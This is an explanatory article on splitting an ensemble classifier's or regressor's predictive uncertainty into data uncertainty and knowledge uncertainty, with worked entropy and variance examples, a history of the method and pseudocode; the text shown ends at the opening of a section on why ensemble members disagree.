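# Decomposing predictive uncertainty into data uncertainty and knowledge uncertainty in ensemble models

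## What are data uncertainty and knowledge uncertainty?

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs, such as photographs, into classes, usually by giving each class a probability. When no class gets a probability near 100 per cent, there are two possible reasons. The input may be compatible with more than one outcome, so that no model could determine the outcome from that input alone. This is called data uncertainty, or aleatoric uncertainty. Or the outcome may be clear from the input, but the model has learned too little to predict it. This is called knowledge uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty. On the usual account, more training data reduce knowledge uncertainty but not data uncertainty. Researchers can estimate the two separately with an ensemble, which is a set of models trained for the same task. The average uncertainty of the models' individual predictions is the estimate of data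 uncertainty, and the disagreement between those predictions is the estimate of knowledge uncertainty.

### Two pictures, one probability

A classifier trained to tell cats from dogs in small daylight photographs could give 50 per cent to each class for two very different pictures. The first is a smudge of brown fur in the style of the training photographs. Of a hundred people who label it, fifty pick cat and fifty pick dog. The second is an infrared picture that any of those people would recognise as a dog. The training set contained no infrared pictures, so this one is an out-of-distribution input, meaning it is unlike the training data.

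A prediction of 50 per cent is the best possible for the brown smudge but a poor one for the infrared dog, which a few hundred labelled infrared pictures would probably improve. The output is the same pair of numbers in both cases, so a reader can't tell them apart from the output alone.

Some photographs split people evenly, but they are rare. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) collected 511,400 human judgements, about 51 for each of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. *How many labelers do you have?* (2022) reports that more than 80 per cent of these images have a unanimous label.

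Summarising the output in one number does not help. The usual summary is entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. To compute it, multiply each outcome's probability p by log₂(1/p) and add up the results:

H = Σ p log₂(1/p)

A fair coin has an entropy of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time has 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.47 bits, and a coin with two heads has zero. The smudge and the infrared dog both have an entropy of one bit, the maximum for two classes.

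The same confusion occurs in real networks. In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier on handwritten digits, some clean and some deliberately ambiguous, then showed it pictures of clothing. (*Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) explains that an ambiguous digit is made by decoding a point between the compressed codes that a neural network assigns to two ordinary digits.) The entropies for the clothing overlapped heavily with those for the ambiguous digits, so no entropy threshold could separate a digit that might be a 4 or a 9 from a picture of a shoe.

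An artificial problem shows this more precisely, because we can calculate how random the label is at every location. *What "Form" of Uncertainty Does Conformal Prediction Quantify?* (2026) uses one with three classes. Entropy reaches the same maximum at the centre, where the three classes are almost equally likely, and far from the data, where the label isn't random at all.

The 50 per cent figure is a simplification, since networks often give a high probability to a wrong class. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) shows an image classifier giving 83 per cent to "typewriter keyboard" and 88 per cent to "stone wall" for two images that it gets wrong. A single output can therefore fail to reveal a lack of knowledge, whether the prediction is confident or evenly split.

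Hüllermeier and Waegeman argue that the difference between data uncertainty and knowledge uncertainty matters because many decisions are not forced. A system may be able to refuse, wait or gather information, and then the reason for a 50 per cent prediction is worth knowing. They compare a coin toss with the question whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person who knows no Swahili might give even odds on both, but a dictionary can settle only the meaning of the word. They grant that someone forced to bet at once on cat or dog should bet the same way on both pictures. There is also a respectable argument that the difference doesn't matter. The statistician Bruno de Finetti held that a probability always expresses a degree of belief, whether the cause is chance or missing information, a view that *It's all in your head* (2026) takes up.

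### A second level of probability

An ordinary trained classifier cannot show whether its uncertainty is data uncertainty or knowledge uncertainty, because training produces only one setting of the network's parameters. These are the network's adjustable numbers, and training searches for a setting that fits the labelled examples well. Given an input, the network computes a score for each class, and a final step called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one. Those numbers are its predictive distribution, the probabilities it gives to the possible outcomes for that input.

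If half the training labels for a certain kind of picture are "cat", a well-fitted network outputs a probability near 50 per cent for such pictures, so its predictive distribution can express data uncertainty. *Evaluating Scalable Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Robust Computer Vision* (2019) points out that the output of a standard classifier can capture this kind of uncertainty but not uncertainty about the parameters. Different parameter settings may fit the training photographs equally well and still give very different answers for an infrared picture, but training finds only one of these settings, and its output doesn't show what the others would predict.

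Expressing that doubt requires probabilities at two levels. Hüllermeier and Waegeman work through the simplest case, a coin that lands heads with probability α. One observer is sure that the coin is fair, so she puts all her belief on α = 0.5. Another has no idea how the coin is weighted, so he spreads his belief evenly over every α from 0 to 1. To predict the next toss, each observer averages α over their beliefs, and both get 0.5. They agree on the lower level, the probability of heads, but have very different upper levels, the distributions over possible values of α.

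The two observers' predictions differ as soon as they see evidence. After ten heads in a row, the observer who was sure the coin was fair still gives heads a probability of 0.5 on the next toss. The other, who began by treating every possible bias as equally likely, updates by Bayes' rule and now gives it 11/12, or about 92 per cent.

For a neural network, the parameters θ take the place of α. Bayesian statistics starts from a prior, a distribution over parameter settings before any data, and multiplies it by how probable each setting makes the training data D. After rescaling, the result is the posterior p(θ | D), the probabilities of the different settings once the data are in. Each setting gives its own predictive distribution for an input x, so the posterior amounts to a distribution over predictive distributions. Averaging them gives one prediction:

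p(y | x, D) = average of p(y | x, θ) over the posterior

The averaging step throws the upper level away, which is how the two coin observers ended up with the same number.

Nobody can compute the exact posterior for a network of useful size. An ensemble is a small, practical stand-in: instead of every plausible parameter setting it uses five, or ten, or a hundred. Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales (2019), in *Ensemble Distribution Distillation*, list several ways to get the members, among them sampling from an approximate posterior, training on resampled versions of the data, and simply training on the same data from different random seeds. They also set out how a good ensemble ought to behave. On a clear, familiar input the members should agree on a confident prediction; on a familiar but ambiguous input they should agree on an even one; and on an unfamiliar input they should give scattered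 predictions. With invented numbers for five members, that looks like this:

| Picture | Probability of "dog" from each member | Average | Entropy of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight photograph of a dog | 0.98, 0.99, 0.97, 0.99, 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.14 bits |
| Brown smudge | 0.52, 0.49, 0.50, 0.51, 0.48 | 0.50 | 1.00 bit |
| Infrared dog | 0.97, 0.04, 0.90, 0.08, 0.51 | 0.50 | 1.00 bit |

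The last column is the total uncertainty, which is the uncertainty of the averaged prediction. It cannot distinguish the smudge from the infrared dog, for the same reason a single classifier cannot. The spread of the individual predictions does distinguish them, and it is the evidence for knowledge uncertainty. This spread is usually measured by mutual information, which is the total uncertainty minus the average entropy of the members.

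Malinin and colleagues want this from an ensemble, but training does not guarantee it. Five networks may all give the infrared dog a 95 per cent probability of being a cat. A single network can also provide a second number. Mukhoti and colleagues could tell digits from clothing by measuring how close an input's internal representation was to those of the training examples, provided that they suitably constrained the network's design.

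### True noise and a model's estimate of it

In the table above, "data uncertainty" is a quantity computed from model outputs. People often use the term to mean a property of the world, and the two can differ greatly.

The true noise of an input x is the spread of p(y | x), the probabilities with which the outcomes y actually occur for that input. A trained model only approximates those probabilities. The infrared dog has zero true noise, since everyone agrees on the label. Yet the five members in the table have an average entropy of 0.46 bits, mostly because one is close to an even split and two others are also uncertain. An analyst who took that average as the data uncertainty would wrongly conclude that infrared pictures of dogs are inherently somewhat ambiguous.

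Engineers face the same problem with wind. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, observe that the wind load on a building is random, but that engineers estimate its statistics from historical records. The engineers' model of the randomness therefore reflects their limited knowledge, and it improves as the records get longer.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) argues that machine-learning research has repeatedly blurred this distinction. It finds that researchers use "aleatoric uncertainty" for the randomness in the training data, the randomness in the evaluation data, the average entropy of a model's predictions across its plausible parameter settings, and the entropy that would remain in its predictions after unlimited data. These can coincide in special cases but in general don't.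 With a finite training set, the average entropy is only an estimate of the entropy that would remain after unlimited data, and sometimes a very inaccurate one.

True noise is also hard to observe, because most inputs come with a single label. CIFAR-10H, the test set relabelled by Peterson and colleagues, is useful because it has 51 judgements per image, so the share of people who choose each class serves as an estimate of p(y | x). With 51 labellers, though, an image whose true split is 50/50 will often come out at 43/57 by chance. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) treats the disagreement as capturing the inherent ambiguity of the label, which is reasonable for a blurred cat. It would be less reasonable for a rare bird, where the disagreement may reflect the labellers' own lack of knowledge, because some of them have never seen one.

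### The split depends on the inputs and the model

Peterson and colleagues chose CIFAR-10 partly because people's answers vary on its tiny images. With sharp photographs of clearly distinct objects, people make too few errors to study. The brown smudge's ambiguity therefore comes from the image's 32-by-32-pixel resolution, and people would probably agree about a photograph of the same animal taken with a better camera.

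A coin toss shows how data uncertainty can become knowledge uncertainty. If a model receives no information about the throw, every toss is the same input and the data uncertainty is one bit. Suppose a high-speed camera then records the starting face, upward speed and rate of spin, and the model receives those measurements. They almost completely determine the result, so the data uncertainty drops to nearly zero. But the model still has to learn how the measurements map onto heads and tails, and after fifty recorded throws it may still output something near 50 per cent because of knowledge uncertainty. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) uses a coin toss in this way. Hüllermeier and Waegeman make the general point that adding features to the input lowers data uncertainty and raises knowledge uncertainty, since the richer problem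 takes more data to learn.

The estimate of data uncertainty also depends on the model class, which is the set of functions that training can choose from. Suppose the class contains only constant predictions, so that each model gives one probability of heads for all throws. Every ensemble member would then predict 50 per cent whatever the camera records. The estimated data uncertainty would include variation that a more flexible model could explain, even though the true data uncertainty given those measurements is close to zero.

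Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split a modelling convention. That is fair, but the split is not arbitrary, because once the inputs and the model class are fixed, how much the outcomes vary for a given input is a matter of fact. Some data uncertainty may also remain whatever inputs are added. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, point out that in standard quantum mechanics no extra measurement would predict when a radioactive atom decays, whereas a die roll is random only under a description that leaves out the details of the throw.

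### Where the terms come from

"Aleatoric" comes from the Latin *alea*, a game of dice, and "epistemic" from the Greek *episteme*, knowledge. The distinction is old in the study of probability, and engineers have long relied on it to assess the safety of structures. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) give a practical definition in which an uncertainty is epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory if not. This definition depends on what the modeller can do, so it fits the coin and the camera well.

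The distinction between data uncertainty and knowledge uncertainty appeared in scattered machine learning work in the early 2010s, including a 2014 study of medical decisions by Senge and colleagues. Bickford Smith and colleagues trace its popularity to Gal's doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2016), which presented total uncertainty as the sum of the two, and to the work that followed. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) applied the idea to networks that label every pixel of a street scene. Estimated data uncertainty was higher along the edges of objects and for distant objects, while estimated knowledge uncertainty was higher on pixels that were hard to interpret. In one failure, the network missed a footpath, and knowledge uncertainty was high across it but data uncertainty was not.

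*Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* (Malinin and Gales, 2018) distinguishes data uncertainty, model uncertainty about the parameters, and "distributional" uncertainty for inputs unlike the training data. A year later, Malinin and colleagues used only two components, data uncertainty and knowledge uncertainty. They use "knowledge uncertainty" both for out-of-distribution inputs and for ordinary inputs from regions where training examples are sparse.

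Other terms overlap with these but don't match them exactly. "Model uncertainty" is often a synonym for knowledge uncertainty, as in Kendall and Gal, but Hüllermeier and Waegeman use it only for doubt about whether the model class is right. Physicists divide errors into statistical ones, which shrink as data accumulate, and systematic ones, which persist until someone corrects an assumption. Haußmann and colleagues warn against equating systematic error with knowledge uncertainty and statistical error with data uncertainty. For instance, the error bar on a measured decay rate is statistical, but it describes incomplete knowledge of the rate. More observations shrink it without making individual decays any less random.

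## How does an ensemble split its uncertainty into two numbers?

For a classifier, the calculation needs only the probabilities that the members output for one input. Write pₘ(y) for the probability that member m gives to outcome y, and M for the number of members. The first step is to average these probabilities, outcome by outcome:

p̄(y) = (1/M) Σₘ pₘ(y)

The entropy of this averaged prediction, H(p̄), is the total uncertainty. The second step is to work out the entropy of each member's own prediction, H(pₘ), and average the M results. This average is the estimate of data uncertainty. The third step subtracts it from the total, and the remainder is the estimate of knowledge uncertainty:

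knowledge uncertainty = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ)

The total is the entropy of the members' averaged prediction, and the data term is the average of their individual entropies, so the two differ only in the order of operations. When all the members make the same prediction, the two are equal and the remainder is zero. When the members disagree, the averaged prediction has higher entropy than the members do on average, and the remainder is the size of that increase.

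Malinin and colleagues call the subtracted term "expected data uncertainty". This is more precise than the usual name because the term is an average of the members' estimates, not the true noise.

The knowledge uncertainty is 1.00 − 0.46 = 0.54 bits for the infrared dog and less than 0.001 bits for the brown smudge.

### Three small ensembles

An example with four members and two classes, "dog" and "cat", shows how the split behaves. The table lists only the probability of "dog", since the probability of "cat" is one minus that.

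| Members' probability of "dog" | Total (bits) | Data (bits) | Knowledge (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.000 | 0.081 | 0.919 |
| 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.971 | 0.808 | 0.163 |

In the first row, every prediction is 0.5, including the average, and every entropy is 1 bit, so all of the uncertainty counts as data uncertainty. In the second row, the average is again 0.5, but a prediction of 0.99 or 0.01 has an entropy of only 0.99 × 0.0145 + 0.01 × 6.64 = 0.081 bits. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from disagreement between confident predictions, so it counts as knowledge uncertainty.

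In the third row, the average prediction is 0.6, which has an entropy of 0.6 × 0.737 + 0.4 × 1.322 = 0.971 bits. The members' own entropies are 0.469, 0.881, 1 and 0.881 bits, with an average of 0.808. The remainder is only 0.163 bits, even though the predictions range from 0.3 to 0.9, because entropy falls slowly as a prediction moves away from 0.5. A member at 0.7 still has 0.88 bits. The remainder is large only when members are confident and contradict each other.

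A count of votes doesn't show how far apart the members' probabilities are. Members at 0.51, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.49 split two against two, like the members in the second row, but their knowledge uncertainty is only 0.0003 bits.

Knowledge uncertainty also depends on where on the probability scale the members disagree. Two members at 0.45 and 0.55 have a knowledge uncertainty of 0.007 bits. Two members at 0.01 and 0.11 are equally far apart but have 0.037 bits, about five times as much. For small disagreements, knowledge uncertainty is roughly V / (1.39 × p̄(1 − p̄)) bits, where V is the variance of the members' probabilities and p̄ is their average. The denominator shrinks as p̄ approaches 0 or 1, so the same variance gives more knowledge uncertainty there. This is sensible because a 1-in-100 risk and a 1-in-9 risk are very different forecasts, while 45 and 55 per cent are both close to a coin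 toss.

### Why the remainder measures disagreement

It isn't obvious that a difference between two entropies should measure disagreement. A short rearrangement shows that it does, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL divergence), a measure of how far one distribution p is from another distribution q:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log₂(p(y) / q(y))

If outcomes follow p but a forecaster believes q, the KL divergence is the forecaster's average extra surprise, in bits, compared with believing p. It is zero when p and q are identical and positive otherwise. Swapping p and q usually changes its value.

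Now take the KL divergence of each member from the averaged prediction, and average over the members. The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, so the result splits into two sums:

(1/M) Σₘ KL(pₘ ‖ p̄) = (1/M) Σₘ Σ pₘ(y) log₂ pₘ(y) − (1/M) Σₘ Σ pₘ(y) log₂ p̄(y)

The first sum is the negative of the members' average entropy. In the second sum, log₂ p̄(y) is the same for every member, so averaging over the members replaces pₘ(y) with p̄(y). With its minus sign, the second sum becomes −Σ p̄(y) log₂ p̄(y), which is H(p̄). Together, the two terms give H(p̄) minus the members' average entropy, which is the remainder defined above.

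Knowledge uncertainty is therefore the members' average KL divergence from their mean prediction. For the ensemble at 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the divergences from the mean of 0.6 are 0.326, 0.031, 0.029 and 0.265 bits. Their average is 0.163 bits, as before, and almost all of it comes from the members at 0.9 and 0.3.

Since no KL divergence is negative, the remainder can't be negative either. The shape of the entropy curve gives the same result. Plotted against the probability of "dog", entropy is an arch that rises from zero to a peak of 1 bit in the middle and falls back to zero. The arch is concave, so a straight line between any two points on it lies below it. The average of the members' entropies therefore can't exceed the entropy of their averaged prediction, which is the height of the arch at their average probability. The difference between the two is the knowledge uncertainty, and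 it is zero only when all the members agree.

### The remainder as mutual information

Suppose someone picks a member at random and draws an outcome from its prediction. An observer who doesn't know which member was picked has uncertainty H(p̄) about the outcome. Learning the member reduces that uncertainty, on average, to the data term. This reduction, measured in bits, is the mutual information between the outcome and the choice of member.

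Mutual information is symmetric, so it is also the number of bits that the outcome provides, on average, about the member. For example, the four members of the second ensemble in the table are equally likely before the outcome is known, so the uncertainty about the member is 2 bits. If the outcome is "dog", the two members at 0.99 have a probability of 0.495 each, and the two at 0.01 have 0.005 each. The remaining uncertainty is 0.081 bits about which pair the member belongs to, plus 1 bit about which of the two it is, or 1.081 bits in total. "Cat" gives the same total, so the outcome provides 2 − 1.081 = 0.919 bits, which matches the result of subtracting entropies. People use the formula to choose data for labelling because it gives the information a label is expected to provide about which model is right.

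The full Bayesian version replaces the member's identity with the parameters θ and the equal weights with the posterior. A deep ensemble is a set of networks of the same design trained from different random starting weights. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, treats these networks as samples from the distribution of models that training can produce. The mutual information between outcome and member number then estimates the mutual information between outcome and parameters.

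Knowledge uncertainty estimated from a few members tends to be too low. Their average prediction is usually a little more certain than the average over all the models that training could have produced, so the total comes out low, while the data term has no such bias. With one member, the estimate is always zero. With five independent members that disagree only slightly, it is about a fifth too low on average. The estimate also has a ceiling, because it measures how much an outcome reveals about which member produced it, and that can't exceed the uncertainty about the member's identity. With five members, the ceiling is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits, even on a problem with a thousand classes, where the total can reach almost 10 bits.

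The split also depends on what counts as a member. In the ensemble with two members at 0.99 and two at 0.01, we can pair each confident "dog" with a confident "cat" and treat each pair's average as the prediction of a single model. This gives two models, both at 0.5. The total is still 1 bit, but it is now all data uncertainty. Kirsch writes this as a chain rule: the disagreement among all the members equals the disagreement between the groups plus the average disagreement within them. Here the disagreement between the groups is zero, and the average disagreement within them is 0.919 bits.

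The algebra holds for any set of models, whether or not they represent the posterior well. In *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) tested how much the quality of that representation matters. They used the formula to pick the most informative example in a cancer dataset, with several approximations to the posterior, and compared each choice with the best one under extensive sampling. One standard approximation lost about 7.5 per cent of the available information and another lost about 42 per cent.

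### The split for numerical predictions

In regression, where the goal is to predict a number such as a price or a temperature, each member has to output a mean μₘ and a variance σₘ². The variance is the member's estimate of how much outcomes scatter around the mean. An ensemble of models that output only the mean, as many regression models do, can still show disagreement, but it has no estimate of data uncertainty.

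Entropy is awkward in this setting. Members usually predict bell-shaped normal distributions, and the average of several normal distributions is generally a lumpy shape whose entropy has no simple formula. Malinin, Prokhorenkova and Ustimenko (2020), in *Uncertainty in Gradient Boosting via Ensembles*, therefore measure uncertainty by variance. (Gradient boosting builds a model from a long series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it.)

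The derivation uses the fact that a variance is the average of the squares minus the square of the average. For member m, the average of y² is σₘ² + μₘ². Averaging over the members gives the average of y² under the ensemble's combined prediction:

average of y² = (1/M) Σₘ σₘ² + (1/M) Σₘ μₘ²

The combined prediction has mean μ̄, the average of the members' means. Subtracting μ̄² gives its variance:

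total variance = (1/M) Σₘ σₘ² + [(1/M) Σₘ μₘ² − μ̄²]

The expression in square brackets is the variance of the members' means. The total variance is therefore the average of the members' variances, which is the data uncertainty, plus the variance of their means, which is the knowledge uncertainty. This is the law of total variance. Both terms are sums of squares, so neither can be negative.

An ensemble might have three members with means 2, 4 and 6 and variances 1, 1 and 4. The data uncertainty is the average variance, (1 + 1 + 4)/3 = 2. The means average 4, and their squared distances from 4 are 4, 0 and 4, so the knowledge uncertainty is (4 + 0 + 4)/3 ≈ 2.67. The total is 4.67. The sum of the squared distances has to be divided by the number of members. Dividing by one less, as statisticians often do when estimating a variance from a sample, would give a knowledge uncertainty of 4, and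 the two parts would no longer add up to the variance of the combined prediction.

The variance split also works for a two-class classifier with outcomes coded as 0 and 1. The ensemble whose members predict 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 has a total variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, of which 0.19 is data uncertainty and 0.05 is knowledge uncertainty. Knowledge uncertainty is 21 per cent of the total by this measure and 17 per cent by entropy. A statement such as "a fifth of the uncertainty is due to lack of knowledge" is therefore imprecise unless it includes the measure used.

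#### What variance leaves out

Malinin and colleagues note that this version uses only means and variances, so it can miss other differences between the members' predictions. Suppose one model predicts that a parcel will arrive at either noon or two o'clock, with equal probability, and another predicts a bell curve around one o'clock with a standard deviation of an hour. Both predictions have the same mean and variance, so the variance split gives zero knowledge uncertainty, even though one o'clock is impossible under the first model and the most likely time under the second. The split also gives zero knowledge uncertainty when members predict the same mean but different amounts of noise. Mutual information would be positive in both cases.

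The other limit is that variance depends on scale. Changing the unit from metres to centimetres multiplies every variance by 10,000. Even with a fixed unit, the problem remains if predictions differ widely in size. If members disagree by 2 per cent about the price of a house, the knowledge uncertainty is a hundred times greater for a house worth two million than for one worth two hundred thousand. According to the gradient-boosting paper, this can cause trouble when predictions for familiar and unfamiliar inputs have very different scales, since a threshold set on one scale may mean little on the other.

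Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2018), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, point out that variances have squared units, which can be undesirable, and suggest taking square roots. This restores the original unit, but the two parts no longer add up to the total. In the example above, the square roots of 2 and 2.67 are about 1.41 and 1.63, which add up to about 3.05, while the square root of the total, 4.67, is about 2.16.

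Variance and mutual information can rank inputs in opposite orders. An undated note, *Decompositions into “Unexplained” and “Explained” Uncertainty*, compares the two splits when all the distributions are normal. Mutual information then depends on the ratio of the total variance to the members' own variances. If every member predicts the same noise variance σ², and the means of a large ensemble follow a normal distribution with variance τ², the mutual information is ½ log₂(1 + τ²/σ²) bits.

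Suppose the means have a variance of 3 and the noise variance is 1 for one input, while for another the variances are 30 and 100. The variance split gives the second input ten times as much knowledge uncertainty. Mutual information is 1 bit for the first and 0.19 bits for the second, because disagreement that is small compared with the noise barely changes what one should expect to see. The variance split is better if the user cares about the size of a possible error in the mean, and mutual information is better if the user cares about how much an observation would reveal.

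#### Entropy for numbers, by sampling

Entropy can still be used for numerical predictions by estimating it from samples. Depeweg and colleagues did this with a Bayesian neural network, which has a distribution over its weights instead of a single setting. Their network also takes a random number as an extra input, so even one setting of the weights can predict a distribution with two peaks. They drew many outcomes and estimated the total entropy from the distances between neighbouring draws. Then they fixed one setting of the weights at a time, estimated the entropy of its outcomes, averaged over settings and subtracted this average from the total. They caution that such estimates become difficult when the output has many dimensions.

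In one test, the noise varied with the input, and the 750 training points were dense in the middle and at both ends but sparse in between. The knowledge term was highest in the sparse regions, as it should be, while the total uncertainty did not distinguish them. Another test used a simulated system in which an agent that moves past one edge of a square returns to the opposite side. The knowledge term was highest at a corner along that edge, although a different corner had fewer training examples. The sudden jump is harder to learn than the rest of the system, so the knowledge uncertainty there took longer to fall. The knowledge term can thus reflect how hard the remaining behavior is to learn, as well as how many examples are nearby.

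These are artificial problems chosen to show the effect, and the outcome depended on how the researchers approximated the posterior. One setting of their method gave a split similar to that of a slow, trusted sampling procedure, but other settings did not.

### Two other measures of disagreement

Mutual information compares each member with the average. One could also compare the members with each other, or measure the divergence in the opposite direction. Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, set out both alternatives:

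expected pairwise KL divergence = (1/M²) Σₘ Σₙ KL(pₘ ‖ pₙ)

reverse mutual information = (1/M) Σₘ KL(p̄ ‖ pₘ)

The pairwise measure draws outcomes from one randomly chosen member and calculates how much lower a second member's log-probability for them is, on average, than the first's. The reverse measure draws outcomes from the averaged prediction and calculates how much lower each member's log-probability for them is, on average, than that of the averaged prediction. Malinin and Gales introduced the reverse measure and present the pairwise one as an existing alternative.

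A simple equation connects the three:

expected pairwise KL divergence = mutual information + reverse mutual information

Since the reverse measure can't be negative, the pairwise measure is never smaller than mutual information. For the ensembles in which the members disagree, the values in bits are:

| Members' probability of "dog" | Mutual information | Reverse mutual information | Expected pairwise KL |
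|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.919 | 2.329 | 3.248 |
| 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.163 | 0.197 | 0.360 |

When the members differ moderately, the reverse measure is close to mutual information and the pairwise measure is about twice as large. When the members are confident and opposed, the three measures diverge. Moving the first ensemble from 0.99 and 0.01 to 0.999 and 0.001 raises its mutual information only from 0.919 to 0.989 bits, because mutual information can't exceed 1 bit in a two-class problem. The pairwise measure, which has no upper limit, rises from 3.25 to 4.97 bits. A single member that gives almost no probability to an outcome can therefore dominate the pairwise and reverse measures.

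#### Why only mutual information gives a clean sum

All three are measures of disagreement, but only mutual information fits the equation "total = data + knowledge". To see why, define one more quantity, the cross-entropy C. It is the average surprise of a randomly chosen member at outcomes drawn from the averaged prediction:

C = −(1/M) Σₘ Σ p̄(y) log₂ pₘ(y)

Splitting the logarithms as before gives:

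mutual information = H(p̄) − average entropy of the members

expected pairwise KL divergence = C − average entropy of the members

reverse mutual information = C − H(p̄)

Adding the data term to the pairwise measure gives C rather than the total uncertainty. For the members at 0.99 and 0.01, C is 3.33 bits, but the averaged prediction is an even split between two outcomes, so the total uncertainty is only 1 bit. The reverse measure contains the total uncertainty but has no data term. Using it as the knowledge term would make the data uncertainty 1 − 2.33 = −1.33 bits, which has no meaning. Mutual information and the data term add up to the total uncertainty, which is a reason to prefer mutual information for reporting shares of a whole. This doesn't prove that mutual information is the best detector of unfamiliar inputs, since a detector only has to rank inputs correctly.

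Malinin and Gales had a practical reason for using the reverse measure. They studied models that translate text or transcribe speech one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. These models have far too many possible outputs to sum over, so they had to estimate each measure from a few sampled sentences. Estimating mutual information directly requires sentences drawn from each member separately, whereas the reverse measure requires only sentences drawn from the averaged prediction, which the ensemble generates anyway.

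One test used an ensemble of ten English-to-German translation models that received French sentences. Each measure was scored by AUROC, the probability that a random French sentence gets a higher uncertainty than a random English one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With all three measures approximated token by token, mutual information scored 0.65, the pairwise measure 0.71 and the reverse measure 0.75. In a speech-recognition test, where models trained on audiobooks received recordings of meetings, all three scored about 0.95. The reverse measure's advantage in translation is hard to attribute to its definition alone, because the token-by-token approximation approaches the right value for that measure as the number of samples grows, but not for the other two.

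### Who introduced what

The mutual information formula began as a way to choose experiments. In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed a measure of the information that an experiment provides. David MacKay's *Information-based objective functions for active data selection* (1992) derives three criteria for choosing a Bayesian learner's next measurement, each for a different thing one might want to learn about. All three assume that the set of candidate models is correct, which MacKay noted "may prove to be their main weakness". In 2005 Paninski wrote about choosing experiments by the information they give about a model's parameters, and noted similar ideas in statistics, computer vision and machine learning.

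Houlsby and colleagues start from an objective they attribute to MacKay and others, the expected fall in the entropy of the parameters once the new label is known. It is hard to compute directly because a network has many parameters and the calculation needs a new posterior for every possible label of every candidate input. They used the symmetry of mutual information to rewrite it as H(p̄) minus the average entropy of the members' predictions. Both terms concern only the possible labels, and one posterior serves for all the candidates. They named the method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, or BALD.

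Parts of this already existed. Houlsby and colleagues describe Maximum Entropy Sampling, a method from 2000 that also uses the entropy of the outcome. It was designed for regression with the same amount of noise everywhere, which gives a constant second term that can be ignored. Query by Committee, from 1992, took votes from a set of models and selected the inputs with the closest votes for labeling.

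Subtracting the data term helps only if data uncertainty varies enough between inputs to change their ranking. Experiments in the BALD paper illustrate this. In one artificial dataset, a block of noisy examples lay on the boundary between two classes. Maximum Entropy Sampling performed poorly because it did not account for the noise, and Query by Committee performed poorly because votes don't reflect how confident the models are. On many real datasets, however, Maximum Entropy Sampling did as well as BALD, which Houlsby and colleagues took as a sign that those datasets contained little noise.

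Houlsby and colleagues wrote about model uncertainty and observation uncertainty for the purpose of choosing data. In 2018, two years after Gal's thesis, Depeweg and colleagues presented the entropy split and the variance split together, labelled the parts "epistemic" and "aleatoric", and showed that the epistemic part of the entropy split is the same quantity used to choose data in MacKay's framework. Later papers on ensembles often cite Depeweg and colleagues for the decomposition, although they did not invent the underlying mathematics. The law of total variance is a standard result in probability, and Kirsch credits Kendall and Gal (2017) with using it earlier to split uncertainty.

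### Pseudocode

An easy mistake in an implementation is to average the members' raw scores before softmax turns them into probabilities. If two members give a class probabilities of 0.5 and 0.999, the average probability is 0.75 and the knowledge uncertainty is 0.31 bits. Averaging their scores first gives a prediction of 0.97, whose entropy is lower than the members' average entropy, so the computed knowledge uncertainty is −0.31 bits. The proof that knowledge uncertainty can't be negative applies only when the probabilities are averaged.

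The other mistake is to mix units. The *Uncertainty* page in the documentation of CatBoost, an open-source gradient boosting library, gives both splits. It uses natural logarithms for the entropies, so the results are in nats, and one nat is 1.44 bits. In nats, the ensemble at 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 has a total uncertainty of 0.673, a data uncertainty of 0.560 and a knowledge uncertainty of 0.113. A threshold chosen in bits would be too high for these values.

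```
entropy(p):
    return sum of p[k] * log2(1 / p[k]) over all k with p[k] > 0

split_classifier(P):             # P[m][k] = member m's probability for class k
    for each class k:
        mean[k] = average of P[m][k] over members m
    total     = entropy(mean)
    data      = average of entropy(P[m]) over members m
    knowledge = total - data     # set tiny negative rounding errors to 0
    return total, data, knowledge

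split_regression(mu, var):       # one mean and one variance per member
    centre    = average of mu[m] over members m
    data      = average of var[m] over members m
    knowledge = average of (mu[m] - centre)^2 over members m
    total     = data + knowledge
    return total, data, knowledge
```

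## Why do ensemble members disagree, and when do they fail to?

We can safely interpret disagreement among ensemble members as missing knowledge only if they disagree whenever they lack knowledge and for no other reason. Real ensembles do not fully meet either condition.

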